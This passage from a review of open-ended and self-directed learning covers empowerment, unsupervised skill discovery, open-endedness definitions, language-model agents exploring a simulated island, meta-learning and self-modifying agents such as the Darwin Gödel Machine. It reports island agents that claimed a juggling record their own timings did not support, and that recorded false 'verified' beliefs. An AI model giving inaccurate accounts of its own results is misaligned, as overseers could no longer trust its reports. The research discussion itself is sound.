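| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

In the corner, the robot still has five actions, but two of them run into walls and have the same result as staying put. If the open floor were so slippery that every action took the robot to one of the five cells at random, empowerment would be zero, because the robot couldn't choose which cell it ended up in. Novelty search doesn't discount random outcomes in this way. If a designer described behaviour by what a robot's camera sees, a robot could keep scoring as novel forever by watching static on a television.

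Empowerment thus measures the size of a choice space by the number of results an agent can bring about. The arithmetic system that stored "quadruple" went from seven reachable numbers to fifteen, which raises its empowerment from 2.81 to 3.91 bits. If it stores "double, add 1" instead, it can reach every number from 1 to 15, which is also fifteen results and 3.91 bits. With "quadruple" it can produce 64 but not 7, while "double, add 1" lets it produce 7 but not 64. A system that kept whichever instruction raised its empowerment most would rank the two equally.

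Raising empowerment doesn't always revise a choice space. A robot that walks from a corner to the open floor gains options without learning anything, and it loses them when it walks back. If it learns to unlock a door, it gains options that last.

The measure also depends on how a designer describes the robot's state. Suppose the north wall of the corner has a light switch that the robot presses when it bumps into the wall. If the state includes the light, the corner has four possible results instead of three, and its empowerment rises to 2 bits. If the state includes only position, the switch adds nothing. The designer also chooses how many moves ahead to look, but computation limits this choice. Five actions over ten moves give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) uses empowerment as a basis for learning representations.

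### Skills as new actions

An agent can also enlarge its choice space by learning skills. In reinforcement learning, these are usually options, which are routines that serve as new actions. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) describes an option as a policy, which determines what to do in each situation, and a condition for stopping. A higher-level chooser selects an option, the option's policy acts until the stopping condition is met, and then the chooser decides again. An ordinary action is an option that lasts one step, so the chooser can compare "move left" with "cross the room" directly. If crossing the room takes 50 steps, a robot limited to ten decisions can do it only if it has an option for crossing the room.

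Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, showed how an agent can learn skills with no task reward. Their method, DIAYN, repeats four steps:

1. The program picks one of a fixed number of skill labels, *z*, at random.
2. The agent acts according to that skill for a whole episode.
3. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state *s* the agent visits and estimates the probability, *q*(*z*|*s*), that it is following skill *z*.
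4. The skill earns a reward of ln *q*(*z*|*s*) − ln *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of picking that label, and the discriminator learns to guess better.

With six skills, *p*(*z*) is 1/6. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is about 1.69. If it can only guess, the reward is 0, and if it gives the right skill a probability of 0.05, the reward is about −1.20. The method also encourages each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which pushes the skills apart.

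A simulated two-legged runner learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. Some of these skills solved standard test problems, although the program had never received the rewards for those problems. Others did not help with the problems, as one would expect from a method that scores falling over in a recognisable way as highly as running.

Picking the labels at random mattered because an earlier method that learned which skills to pick soon practised only a handful. This happened because the skills that were already more diverse got more practice and improved further.

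To test whether skills learned without reward were useful, Eysenbach and colleagues took the skill that scored highest on a task and trained it further with the task's reward. On three simulated robots, this was faster than starting from scratch, though the comparison doesn't count the time spent learning the skills.

### Making skills go somewhere

A weakness of DIAYN is that its skills can be easy to tell apart without being very different. If six skills make a robot hold its arm still at six slightly different heights, a good discriminator can identify each one perfectly, so moving the arm further would not increase the robot's reward. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) note in *METRA* that methods of this kind often learn simple, static behaviours.

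Their own method, METRA, measures how far apart states are by the smallest number of steps it takes to get from one to the other. It learns a map *φ* that assigns each state a point, such that states one step apart are at most one unit apart on the map. Each skill is a direction *z* on this map, and its reward for moving from state *s* to *s*′ is

*r* = (*φ*(*s*′) − *φ*(*s*)) · *z*

Over an episode, the intermediate positions cancel, so the total reward depends only on where the robot started and finished. In a corridor where each step moves the robot one unit on the map, a skill for going right gets a reward of 50 for fifty steps to the right and zero for rocking back and forth.

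In five simulated environments, METRA learned a wider range of movements than most earlier methods. Park, Rybkin and Levine report that it was the first method of its type to learn varied ways of moving for a four-legged robot and a humanoid from camera images alone. Methods that tried to visit every new state did badly even with a simpler robot, because there was always another combination of joint angles to try. The missing outer walls caused the same kind of problem.

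By 2026 METRA had become the method that new work tried to improve on. In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) identify two faults in it. First, a skill's meaning drifts during training, so the same label can produce different movements at different stages, yet the program keeps learning from old records as if the meaning had not changed. Second, a skill may work only where the robot learned it. If a robot always starts at the same spot during training, it may behave differently under the same label when it starts somewhere else.

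Their system, GenDa, relabels each old record with the direction the robot actually moved on the current map. It also hides from the skills most of the information the map already captures, such as the robot's absolute position. After training the skills without any task, Park, Oh and colleagues froze them and trained a higher-level controller to choose among them, rewarding it with 1 for reaching a goal. The table gives some of the success rates, including those of CSF, another recent method.

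| Robot and task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual starting point | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random starting point | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Four-legged robot, usual starting point | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Four-legged robot, random starting point | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, random starting point | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

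The skills were frozen before any goal appeared, so the reward can't have created them. It only trained the controller to choose which skills to use and when. The table therefore separates the growth of a choice space from the test of its usefulness unusually well. It also shows that a repertoire can look larger than it is. METRA's humanoid reached about half its goals from the usual starting point but almost none from random ones, so it couldn't rely on many of its skills as alternatives.

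The measure still favours some behaviours over others. Both METRA and GenDa reward movement over long distances, which Park, Oh and colleagues say hinders the fine movements a robot needs to handle objects. A robot hand trained this way might learn to sweep a cup across the room before it learned to turn the cup by its handle.

### Letting reward choose among unrewarded skills

An agent can start on a task before it has finished learning skills. Lintunen and Machado's system, Wayfarer, does both at once while it plays Atari video games. One network learns to detect features of the game that change slowly as the agent plays, such as which room its character is in. The system creates two options from each feature *u*, one rewarded for increasing *u* and the other for decreasing it. A separate network learns from the game score how valuable each ordinary action and each option is, and the system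 chooses the one with the highest value.

Slow change alone would be a poor guide, because a countdown timer also changes slowly, and an option based on it could get its reward just by waiting. Wayfarer therefore favours features that help to predict which action the agent took, since the agent is more likely to control them.

On ten difficult games, the options raised the median score, measured relative to human play, by a factor of 2.51 after 100 million frames, but raised the mean by a factor of only 1.21, so the benefit varied considerably between games. In *Private Eye*, collecting an important item takes about 600 correct decisions with ordinary actions, but after 6% of the training a single option could reach it. Options learned in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* also worked in rooms the agent had never seen, where they climbed down ladders and avoided skulls.

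The game *Pitfall!* is especially relevant to whether a repertoire can grow without success, because Wayfarer never scored above zero in it. Yet a fifth of the way through training, it had options that crossed a deadly puddle, leapt over holes and travelled underground. Success at the game can't explain these options. The score may still have influenced them indirectly, because the network that learns from the score decides where the agent goes, and the options learn from what happens there. Replacing that network with random choice would show how strong this influence is.

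### Exploring without an engineered measure

In all of these systems, an engineer chose a quantity for the system to increase. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left this quantity out in *Is this machine playing?*. They gave thirteen copies of an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but mentioned no task or reward. Every hour the island was reset, and the agent kept only its text files. The model's weights never changed, so anything the agent learned had to be stored in those files.

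After thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues set the agents four tasks and compared them with thirteen agents whose notes were empty. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point in an hour, against 3.5 for the others. They were no better at building a single tall tower. Six of the experienced agents had discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. When the researchers erased every mention of this from one agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to throw a block onto the highest point, up from 60 seconds.

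These agents gained lasting alternatives without a reward or a novelty score, but they still relied on evaluation. They set their own goals and judged whether their attempts had worked, and the language model already had whatever its training had taught it about what is worth trying. Their judgements were sometimes wrong. One agent wrote a note that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Placing worked and had been available from the start, but the note ruled it out. Once the researchers deleted the note, the agent built significantly taller towers.

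## Systems that set their own tasks

The kitchen robot whose only goals were washing and drying cups could collect hundreds of new movements and still never try to stack anything, because stacking would be a new goal. Researchers call learning that keeps producing new tasks or behaviours without a final goal open-ended learning. Such a system chooses among the many problems it could set itself, so it needs some way to decide which are worth working on.

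### Two definitions of open-ended learning

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the point of view of an observer who watches what a system produces and tries to predict what it will produce next. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products. A system is open-ended for that observer if its products are both novel and learnable:

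- They are novel if there is always a harder one to come. For every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ for which the expected error *ℓ*(*t*, *T*′) is greater than *ℓ*(*t*, *T*).
- They are learnable if seeing more of them always helps. Whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, the expected error *ℓ*(*t*′, *T*) is smaller than *ℓ*(*t*, *T*).

Suppose a robot cook serves one soup a day, using ingredients from an endless shelf of jars, and a diner tries to predict the soups.

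| How the cook chooses | Novel? | Learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| It picks ten jars at random from the same hundred every day | No, once the diner has worked out the odds | Yes |
| It moves to an unrelated hundred jars every week | Yes | No, because the old soups say nothing about the next jars |
| It replaces one ingredient of yesterday's soup, choosing from a steadily growing number of jars | Yes | Yes |

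Only the last cook is open-ended. Hughes and colleagues rule out the other two cases using the examples of a television showing random static and a television that someone keeps switching to an unrelated channel.

This definition doesn't require the soups to taste good, or the cook to find out whether they do. The diner's errors measure how well she predicts the soups, and the cook never hears about them. A system can therefore be open-ended in this sense without using any evaluative signal. It can also be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues point out that an oracle who knew the perfect strategy for the board game Go would never be surprised by a Go program, however much it surprised human experts.

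Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring any information that helps it do better. They define open-endedness in terms of reward instead, for problems called bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. If *θ* stands for the unknown facts that determine the rewards, the "bit-equivalent" of an average reward *ρ* is

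*B*(*ρ*) = min *I*(*θ*; *A*),

where the minimum is over all ways of choosing an action *A* that earn at least *ρ* on average. *I* is mutual information, the same quantity that empowerment uses. The bit-equivalent is thus the least a learner must know about its environment to do that well. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards whose bit-equivalent grows in proportion to time.

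If the diner gives every soup full marks, the cook needs no information to please her, so the bit-equivalent is zero however inventive the soups are. If the shelf holds only ten jars, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible soups. Ten bits are enough to specify any of them, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed ten. Even with infinitely many possible soups, the bit-equivalent grows only with the logarithm of time if the soups' scores are unrelated. After a thousand days, the cook can do no better than pick the best of the thousand soups it has tried, which takes about ten bits.

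Zhu and Van Roy's example of an environment that does qualify can be described as a cook making soup from an endless shelf of ingredients. Each ingredient adds a fixed amount to the soup's score, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about one in six improves the soup. However many good ingredients the cook has found, there are always more, and finding them requires new information.

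A standard method called Thompson sampling, in which a learner draws a plausible guess from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true, fails in this environment. On an endless shelf, any such guess makes about one in six of the untasted ingredients look good, so the cook would add infinitely many of them and lose a point on each, on average. A cook that permanently restricts itself to the first *M* jars avoids these losses but can never use more than *M* bits. The cook can instead begin with a few jars and open more over time. Open-ended learning is therefore possible in this environment if the learner's choice space grows at a suitable rate, but not if it stays fixed. Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge, however, that someone has to give their agent the sequence of things to learn about. They prove that a suitable schedule exists but don't show that the agent could discover it.

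The definitions give different results for a cook whose diner likes everything, because Hughes and colleagues ask whether a system's products keep changing in a way that someone can follow, while Zhu and Van Roy ask whether the system must keep learning to keep improving. Zhu and Van Roy's definition is the better test of improvement, but it applies only where there is a reward, so we can't use it to determine whether open-ended learning is possible without a success signal.

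### A robot that discovers its own limits

A robot that explores by varying its motor commands may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when learning to push it in ten directions would be more useful. In *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2012) therefore had robots choose outcomes and then work out how to produce them. Their system, SAGG-RIAC, controlled a simulated arm 50 units long with 15 joints. Its goals were points for the hand to reach in an area of 150 by 300 units. The arm could reach less than a ninth of this area, and SAGG-RIAC was given no information about which part.

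1. The robot picks a goal and moves its hand towards it, using what it has learned so far about how the joints move the hand. If the hand goes too far off course, the robot makes 20 small random movements to improve that knowledge.
2. The attempt ends when the hand arrives or the robot has used up its allotted movements. Its competence is minus the remaining distance divided by the starting distance, so 0 means that it arrived and −1 that it got no closer.
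3. The program divides the area into regions and calculates an "interest" score for each one from its last *ζ* goals:

   interest = |total competence in the older half − total competence in the newer half| / *ζ*

4. In 70% of cases, the next goal is a random point in a region chosen according to its interest. In 20% it is a random point anywhere. In the other 10%, the program chooses a region by interest and sets a goal near the one the robot did worst at.

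Suppose *ζ* is 10 and competence in a region averaged −0.8 over the older five goals and −0.4 over the newer five. The region's interest is then |−4 − (−2)| / 10 = 0.2. A region the robot has mastered scores zero, and so does a region where it keeps failing equally badly. The measure is higher for tasks at which the robot's performance is changing.

The robot's measure of interest counts a decline in performance as well as an improvement, because a robot with a broken joint may have to relearn what it once knew. Early in one run, this led the robot to set almost all its goals outside its reach. The program had so far divided the area only crudely, and some large, mostly unreachable regions included a small reachable strip where the robot had done well. As the robot tried the rest of such a region, its average performance there fell, which raised the region's interest score. These attempts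 were still useful, because they led the program to separate the places the hand could reach from those it couldn't.

An engineer had decided that goals would be positions of the hand, and every point in the area was a possible goal from the start. But the robot became able to reach more of these positions reliably, which is a revision of its choice space relative to a budget.

Baranes and Oudeyer also tested choosing goals at random instead of by measured progress. They report that choosing by progress was significantly more efficient. A robot with random goals still sets itself tasks and learns from them, so measuring progress mainly saves time. However, the comparison removes only the signal that selects tasks. The robot still measures its distance from each goal, and without that it could not detect whether an attempt was working.

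That second signal is easy to satisfy. When the robot's hand misses its goal, the program counts each point the hand did reach as a goal achieved, so almost every attempt succeeds at something.

### Tests for admitting a new problem

SAGG-RIAC chooses from a space of goals that an engineer has defined. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's PowerPlay (2013), the system generates a new problem together with a change to its own problem-solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver fails at the new problem and the changed solver solves both it and every previously accepted problem. For example, a program that can sort three numbers might generate the problem of sorting four, along with a change that makes this possible, but it may keep the change only if it can still sort three. This rule is designed to prevent the kind of loss that occurred in the homeostat, which lost each setting when it moved to another.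 PowerPlay needs no external task, but it relies heavily on success signals.

POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019, pairs each agent in a population with its own terrain. The program makes small random changes to the terrains and admits a new one only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents. It also sometimes moves agents between terrains, since a skill learned on one may be needed on another. According to Hughes and colleagues, POET's agents eventually solved terrains that agents trained directly on them could not. This is evidence that inventing intermediate problems helps, but it doesn't show how much the difficulty test contributed.

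Difficulty and progress are poor guides to whether a task is worth doing. A robot could make steady progress at putting a cup one centimetre from the edge of a table, then two, then three. OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The reasoning is that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned what people find interesting, so no one has to define it with a formula.

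| System | What admits a task | Likely result without it |
|---|---|---|
| SAGG-RIAC | A recent change in competence nearby | The robot picks goals at random and learns more slowly |
| PowerPlay | The changed solver passes the new test and all the old ones | The list fills with problems the system can't solve, or new skills replace old ones |
| POET | The terrain is neither too easy nor too hard | Terrains keep appearing, but many have little to teach the agents |
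| OMNI | A language model finds the task interesting | Trivial variations on familiar tasks take up much of the training |

The results for SAGG-RIAC and OMNI come from experiments, while those for PowerPlay and POET are predictions from their rules. Zhang and colleagues found that OMNI did better than programs that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. In all four systems, something other than the test generates new tasks, so they could keep appearing without it. The test determines which of them the learner practises.

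The generators also impose limits. POET will stop producing anything new once its agents can handle every terrain it can describe. Hughes and colleagues discuss another system, AdA, which trains an agent in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, giving priority to those it can learn most from. New abilities began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. Under the redescription argument, a larger fixed space always exists in theory, but here the agent was beginning to reach the limits of that space in practice.

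### Language-model agents with nothing to do

A language model can propose a task in a sentence, which makes it easy to build an agent that sets its own tasks. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built one with Qwen3-4B, a small model, in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. On each run the agent proposed a task, tried to complete it by writing and running code, and saved a summary to a file that it could read on later runs. The researchers let it list, read and write files, and encouraged it in its instructions to be curious.

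The agent was good at completing its own tasks but poor at choosing them. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker, and several programs for recognising perfect numbers and squares. Nachkov and colleagues note that these are common exercises in the data such models learn from. Small changes to the prompt strongly affected the agent's behaviour. It explored its files only if the instructions encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones.

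Much of the repetition came from bad record-keeping. The agent sometimes failed to record a completed task, or recorded the result but not the task, and then set itself the same task again. It chose the most varied tasks when its instructions encouraged it to record each task with its actions and outcome. Novelty search can cycle in the same way when its archive is too small. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent adjusted its next task but didn't save the advice and soon lost it. The study is qualitative and gives no counts, so it shows that these problems occur but not how often.

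Cloos and colleagues left agents on a simulated island without requiring them to propose tasks. Each session opened with the word "Begin", and whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. The agents had no curriculum, and no program checked their achievements. The researchers used a language model to label each stretch of activity from a fixed list, and another model to rate episodes from 0 to 100 on four features of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and activity for its own sake.

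The thirteen agents began in identical conditions but did different things. Eight reached the island's highest point. One set up blocks as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them, and later laid out constellations on the ground. Another drew a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Each time, it reviewed a list of what it had already built and then chose a shape that was missing. No one had programmed the agent to do this, which is close to novelty search with an archive written in ordinary English.

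The agents also learned things from their activities that they could use later. The island had only enough cubes for two five-block towers, and building more required discovering that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes. When the researchers later asked for as many such towers as possible, eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, compared with two of the thirteen newcomers. Deleting every mention of the rock trick from one agent's notes cut its average from six towers to two and left its results on the other three tasks unchanged.

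These results show that the notes carried useful knowledge, but not that choosing its own activities helped an agent acquire it, because the newcomers had spent no time on the island. A fairer comparison would give other agents thirty hours of either randomly chosen activities or assigned tasks unrelated to the final tests.

### Standards left over from training

Agents on the island had no assigned goals, but they did receive feedback. After each command, an agent could read a result such as "PlaceSuccess" or "PickupFailed:OutOfRange". Its note-taking instructions required it to separate what it had verified from what it suspected, and to rewrite any belief it had disproved. The results graded single actions, and the instructions set a standard of accuracy. Both are evaluative, but neither ranks one goal, such as building a tower, above another, such as drawing a butterfly.

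The agents supplied the remaining standards themselves. One celebrated a record of fifty juggling cycles, then checked the timings and found that it had been picking up the cube again before the cube could fly. It cancelled the record and started again under stricter rules. Nobody had asked it to juggle or to do so honestly, and its idea of a fair catch is very unlikely to have come from the island.

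The agents' curiosity may instead have come from their instructions, which described the agent as curious and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues tested this by removing that description and shortening the rest of the prompt for five further agents. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. These agents still received instructions for taking notes and messages urging them on, but the result suggests that the agents' curiosity did not depend on being told to be curious.

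The choice of model made a much larger difference. Five agents using GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 received the full instructions but took up far fewer activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported arranging anything in a pattern on the ground. These agents also ran on different coding software, which may explain part of the gap. Among three Claude models, the strongest, Opus 4.7, accumulated about five times the play scores of the weakest, Haiku 4.5. These comparisons fit the view that training supplies a sense of what is worth doing, but they could also mean that a stronger model is better at working the controls and so can do more on the island.

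Inherited standards can replace an online reward for choosing activities. The Qwen agent's palindrome checker and the island agents' bowling both show where the ideas came from, though one set of ideas was much richer than the other. But an agent can't learn from these standards how a particular world works. It could not have learned from its training that the rock on this island makes cubes, so it had to throw the rock and see what happened.

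Agents that relied on their own judgement without enough checking could lose options. The agent that drew figures had recorded, as a verified fact, that jumping lifted it only about two centimetres and was useless for climbing, although other agents regularly climbed by jumping. It advised itself not to waste time trying, and in thirty hours it never got onto a raised platform.

It is also unclear how long inherited standards can keep a system going. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed body of data can't be open-ended for an observer who has learned to predict that data, because the observer will eventually have seen everything the model can produce. They allow that a model might avoid this limit by recombining ideas and checking the results against something outside itself. The island offered such a check, and throwing a block in mid-jump surprised even its designers.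 But in the second half of its run, the agent that had bowled settled into laying out one ground pattern an hour, including a sundial, a star, Orion and the Big Dipper. By then an observer could have predicted that the next pattern would be another familiar shape made of the same cubes, even if she couldn't have named the shape with confidence.

Removing the inherited standards altogether isn't feasible, because an untrained model couldn't read the island's messages or issue a command. A partial test would let an agent list possible activities and then pick one at random. If agents learned as much this way as when they chose for themselves, their judgement of what was worth doing would matter less than their ability to think of things to do and notice what happened.

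## Meta-learning and self-modification

The agents on the simulated island judged their activities by standards they had brought from training. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the study of how one round of learning can shape another in this way. A fast inner loop learns a particular task, and a slower outer loop around it changes how the inner loop learns. For example, a beginner practises a tennis serve in the inner loop, while in the outer loop her coach revises the lessons after seeing how each class turns out.

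The inner loop can adapt a network without changing its weights. In *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, the outer loop trained networks on a family of restless bandit problems, which resemble slot machines whose payouts drift over time. It adjusted the weights to improve performance within each problem. The weights then stayed fixed, and the networks adapted to new problems through their internal activity alone.

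### How MAML prepares a model to learn

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced a widely used method called MAML. The model has parameters *θ*, and its error on task *i* is *L*ᵢ. The inner loop takes a step of size *α* in the direction that reduces this error:

*θ*ᵢ′ = *θ* − *α*∇*L*ᵢ(*θ*)

The outer loop looks for the starting point that gives the lowest total error after the inner loop has taken its step:

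min over *θ* of Σ *L*ᵢ(*θ*ᵢ′)

The program measures this second error on fresh examples from the same task, so a model gains nothing by memorising the first ones.

An example with two tasks is enough to show what the outer loop does. Suppose task A is to learn the curve *y* = sin *x*, task B is to learn *y* = −sin *x*, and the model predicts *y* = *uv* sin *x*, where *u* and *v* are its parameters. Task A needs *uv* = 1 and task B needs *uv* = −1, so we can use (*uv* − 1)² and (*uv* + 1)² as the errors. The inner loop takes one step with *α* = 1/8.

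| Starting *u* and *v* | Total error before the step | *uv* after a step on A | *uv* after a step on B | Total error after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.125 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the last row, the slope of A's error with respect to *v* is 2*u*(*uv* − 1) = −4. The step therefore moves *v* from 0 to 0.5, which makes *uv* equal to 1. On task B, *v* moves to −0.5 instead.

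Before the step, all three models predict the same flat line. Ordinary training on both tasks at once would not favour any of them, because the two tasks' pulls on *v* cancel out. But the outer loss differs between the models. Starting from *u* = 1, it falls as *u* rises, so the outer loop moves *u* towards 2.

The model could always represent both curves, so its hypothesis class hasn't changed. But in one step, the first model can reach only the flat line, while the third can reach either curve. So the outer loop has revised the choice space, if that means the curves the model can reach in a given number of steps. It still can't go beyond the hypothesis class. For example, no setting of *u* and *v* produces *y* = cos *x*.

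Finn and colleagues meta-trained a small neural network on sine waves of many heights and phases. It could then fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the range, it predicted the other half fairly well, which suggests it had learned that the curves repeat. A network simply trained on all the waves together could not adapt in this way. In a harder test, models had to classify new images after seeing one example from each of five unfamiliar categories. MAML was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 20% for guessing.

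People chose the tasks in these experiments and the errors that both loops reduce. The model needs the inner loop's error to adapt to a new task, and the outer loop's error to improve its starting point, which would otherwise stay random. When simulated animals had to run in a given direction or at a given speed, a random starting point did much worse than the one MAML learned.

### Tasks made without labels

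The outer loop needs many tasks, and labelling them is expensive. Kyle Hsu, Sergey Levine and Chelsea Finn (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning via Meta-Learning*, built tasks from unlabelled images instead:

1. A network trained without labels converts each image into a list of numbers.
2. A clustering program groups images whose lists are similar.
3. For each task, the program picks a few groups and gives them arbitrary labels.
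4. The inner loop learns from a few images in each group, and the outer loop measures the error on other images from the same groups.

The resulting models learned real categories from a few labelled examples better than models trained from scratch, but not as well as models previously trained on human labels.

No person labelled the images, but the outer loop still graded every answer as right or wrong by checking it against the clusters. If the program had labelled the images at random, the model could have learned nothing about the rest from the first few, whatever its starting point. The notion of similarity used to form the clusters therefore supplied some of the information that labels normally provide. It can be a poor substitute, however, because if the images are clustered by background, the model will practise telling snow from grass and may later confuse an arctic fox with a polar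 bear.

Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) did something similar for reinforcement learning in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. They turned each skill that DIAYN finds into a task, and the agent practised learning these tasks quickly. Each task still had a reward, but DIAYN's discriminator supplied it, so nobody wrote a separate one for each task.

### Learning rules discovered by machine

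MAML changes where learning starts but keeps gradient descent as the update rule. Other systems learn the update rule itself. Oh et al. (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained such a rule on toy problems and found that it also worked, to some extent, on Atari games.

A much larger version appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how it replaces the usual equations with a neural network, the meta-network, that determines how an agent should change its behaviour and predictions:

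1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random update rule.
2. A large population of agents learn by this rule, each in its own game.
3. The program estimates how well they perform and calculates which changes to the meta-network would have made them perform better.
4. It makes those changes, and the process repeats.

Afterwards the meta-network stays fixed, and new agents can use it to learn new games. The agents also make predictions whose meaning no engineer specified. During discovery, these predictions came to carry information about upcoming large rewards and how random the agents' choices would become.

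Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari games to discover a rule called Disco57 and tested it on two collections of games not used in its discovery. They then added those collections to the training games to discover a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games, including *NetHack* and *Sokoban*. They report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several benchmarks, and that discovery worked better with more games and more varied ones. The rules also worked for agents with quite different observations and different available actions.

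People still chose the games and the reward that the outer loop increased. An experiment in *GREMLIN*, by the independent researcher Gaspard (2026), helps show how much this choice matters. Gaspard trained a rule of the same type on sixteen games made of random neural networks. One network determined how the game responded to the player's actions, a second picked an arbitrary "correct" action in each situation, and a third assigned arbitrary scores to the states that followed. Gaspard then froze the rule and used it to train new agents on six games designed by people. The table gives the agents' average scores after four million steps, along with those of DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015.

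| Game | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Agents that used the untrained rule, which had no outer evaluation, changed their weights for millions of steps, but on the random games they scored about the same as a player choosing actions at random. A random rule can therefore keep changing an agent without improving it.

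The rule from random games did better than the untrained rule on all six human games, although its training rewards had nothing to do with landing a spacecraft or shooting aliens. So the outer loop's signal doesn't have to come from the tasks the system will face. The signal was still partly selected, because Gaspard kept only games on which a version of DQN could learn to beat simple patterns of action. The evidence also comes from a single discovery run, and results varied a lot between agents. In Space Invaders, three of the five agents trained with the new rule scored over 270 and the other two below 35.

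DQN's lead over Disco103 in four of the six games doesn't contradict the *Nature* results. Gaspard's agents were small, received a short list of numbers instead of images, and had far less training than the agents for which Oh and colleagues designed their rule.

### Undoing changes and proving them

In these systems, a separate program revises the learner. Jürgen Schmidhuber instead wanted a learner to revise its own way of learning. In the 1990s he, Jieyu Zhao and Marco Wiering developed the success-story algorithm, which lets a learner make almost any change to itself but undoes changes that aren't followed by a higher rate of reward.

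The algorithm keeps a record of each change and of what it replaced. Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward received by time *t*, and let *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on be the times of the changes still in force. At each check, the following must hold:

*R*(*t*)/*t* < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*₁))/(*t* − *v*₁) < (*R*(*t*) − *R*(*v*₂))/(*t* − *v*₂) < …

The average reward since each change must be higher than the average since the change before it, and the average since the first change must be higher than the average over the learner's whole life. If the condition fails, the algorithm undoes the most recent change and tests again, until the condition holds or no changes remain.

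Suppose a robot washes 50 cups in its first 100 hours and then makes change A. It washes 70 cups in the next 100 hours, makes change B, and washes 60 in the 100 hours after that. At hour 300, its averages are 0.60 cups an hour over its whole life, 0.65 since A and 0.60 since B. The condition fails because the rate has dropped since B, so the algorithm keeps A and undoes B, even though the robot was still faster after B than before it made any changes.

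The test compares rates but doesn't identify what caused them. If the family had guests during A's trial period, the extra dirty cups might explain the improvement. Repeated checks help somewhat, since a change that passes one check can fail a later one.

If the robot never received any reward, every average would be zero. No average would be higher than another, so the algorithm would undo every change at the next check. No change can last without a success signal because the designers made success a condition for keeping changes.

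Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, runs a program for its current task alongside a search for proofs. The machine's starting assumptions describe its hardware, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that determines how good each outcome is. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, including the proof search, but only after proving that the rewrite will lead to higher expected utility than continuing to search.

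A Gödel machine therefore doesn't need to fail first or to try a change out, but it does need a standard. If its utility function gave every outcome the same value, it could never prove that a rewrite was worth making. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for most changes to an AI system, proving a benefit is impossible in practice. Even an extra testing tool, which might seem certain to help a coding agent, can suit one setup and confuse the agent in another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that no feasible implementation of a Gödel machine existed before powerful language-model agents.

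### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replace proof with testing. Their system begins with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The model itself never changes, but the agent can rewrite the code around it. Each round has four steps:

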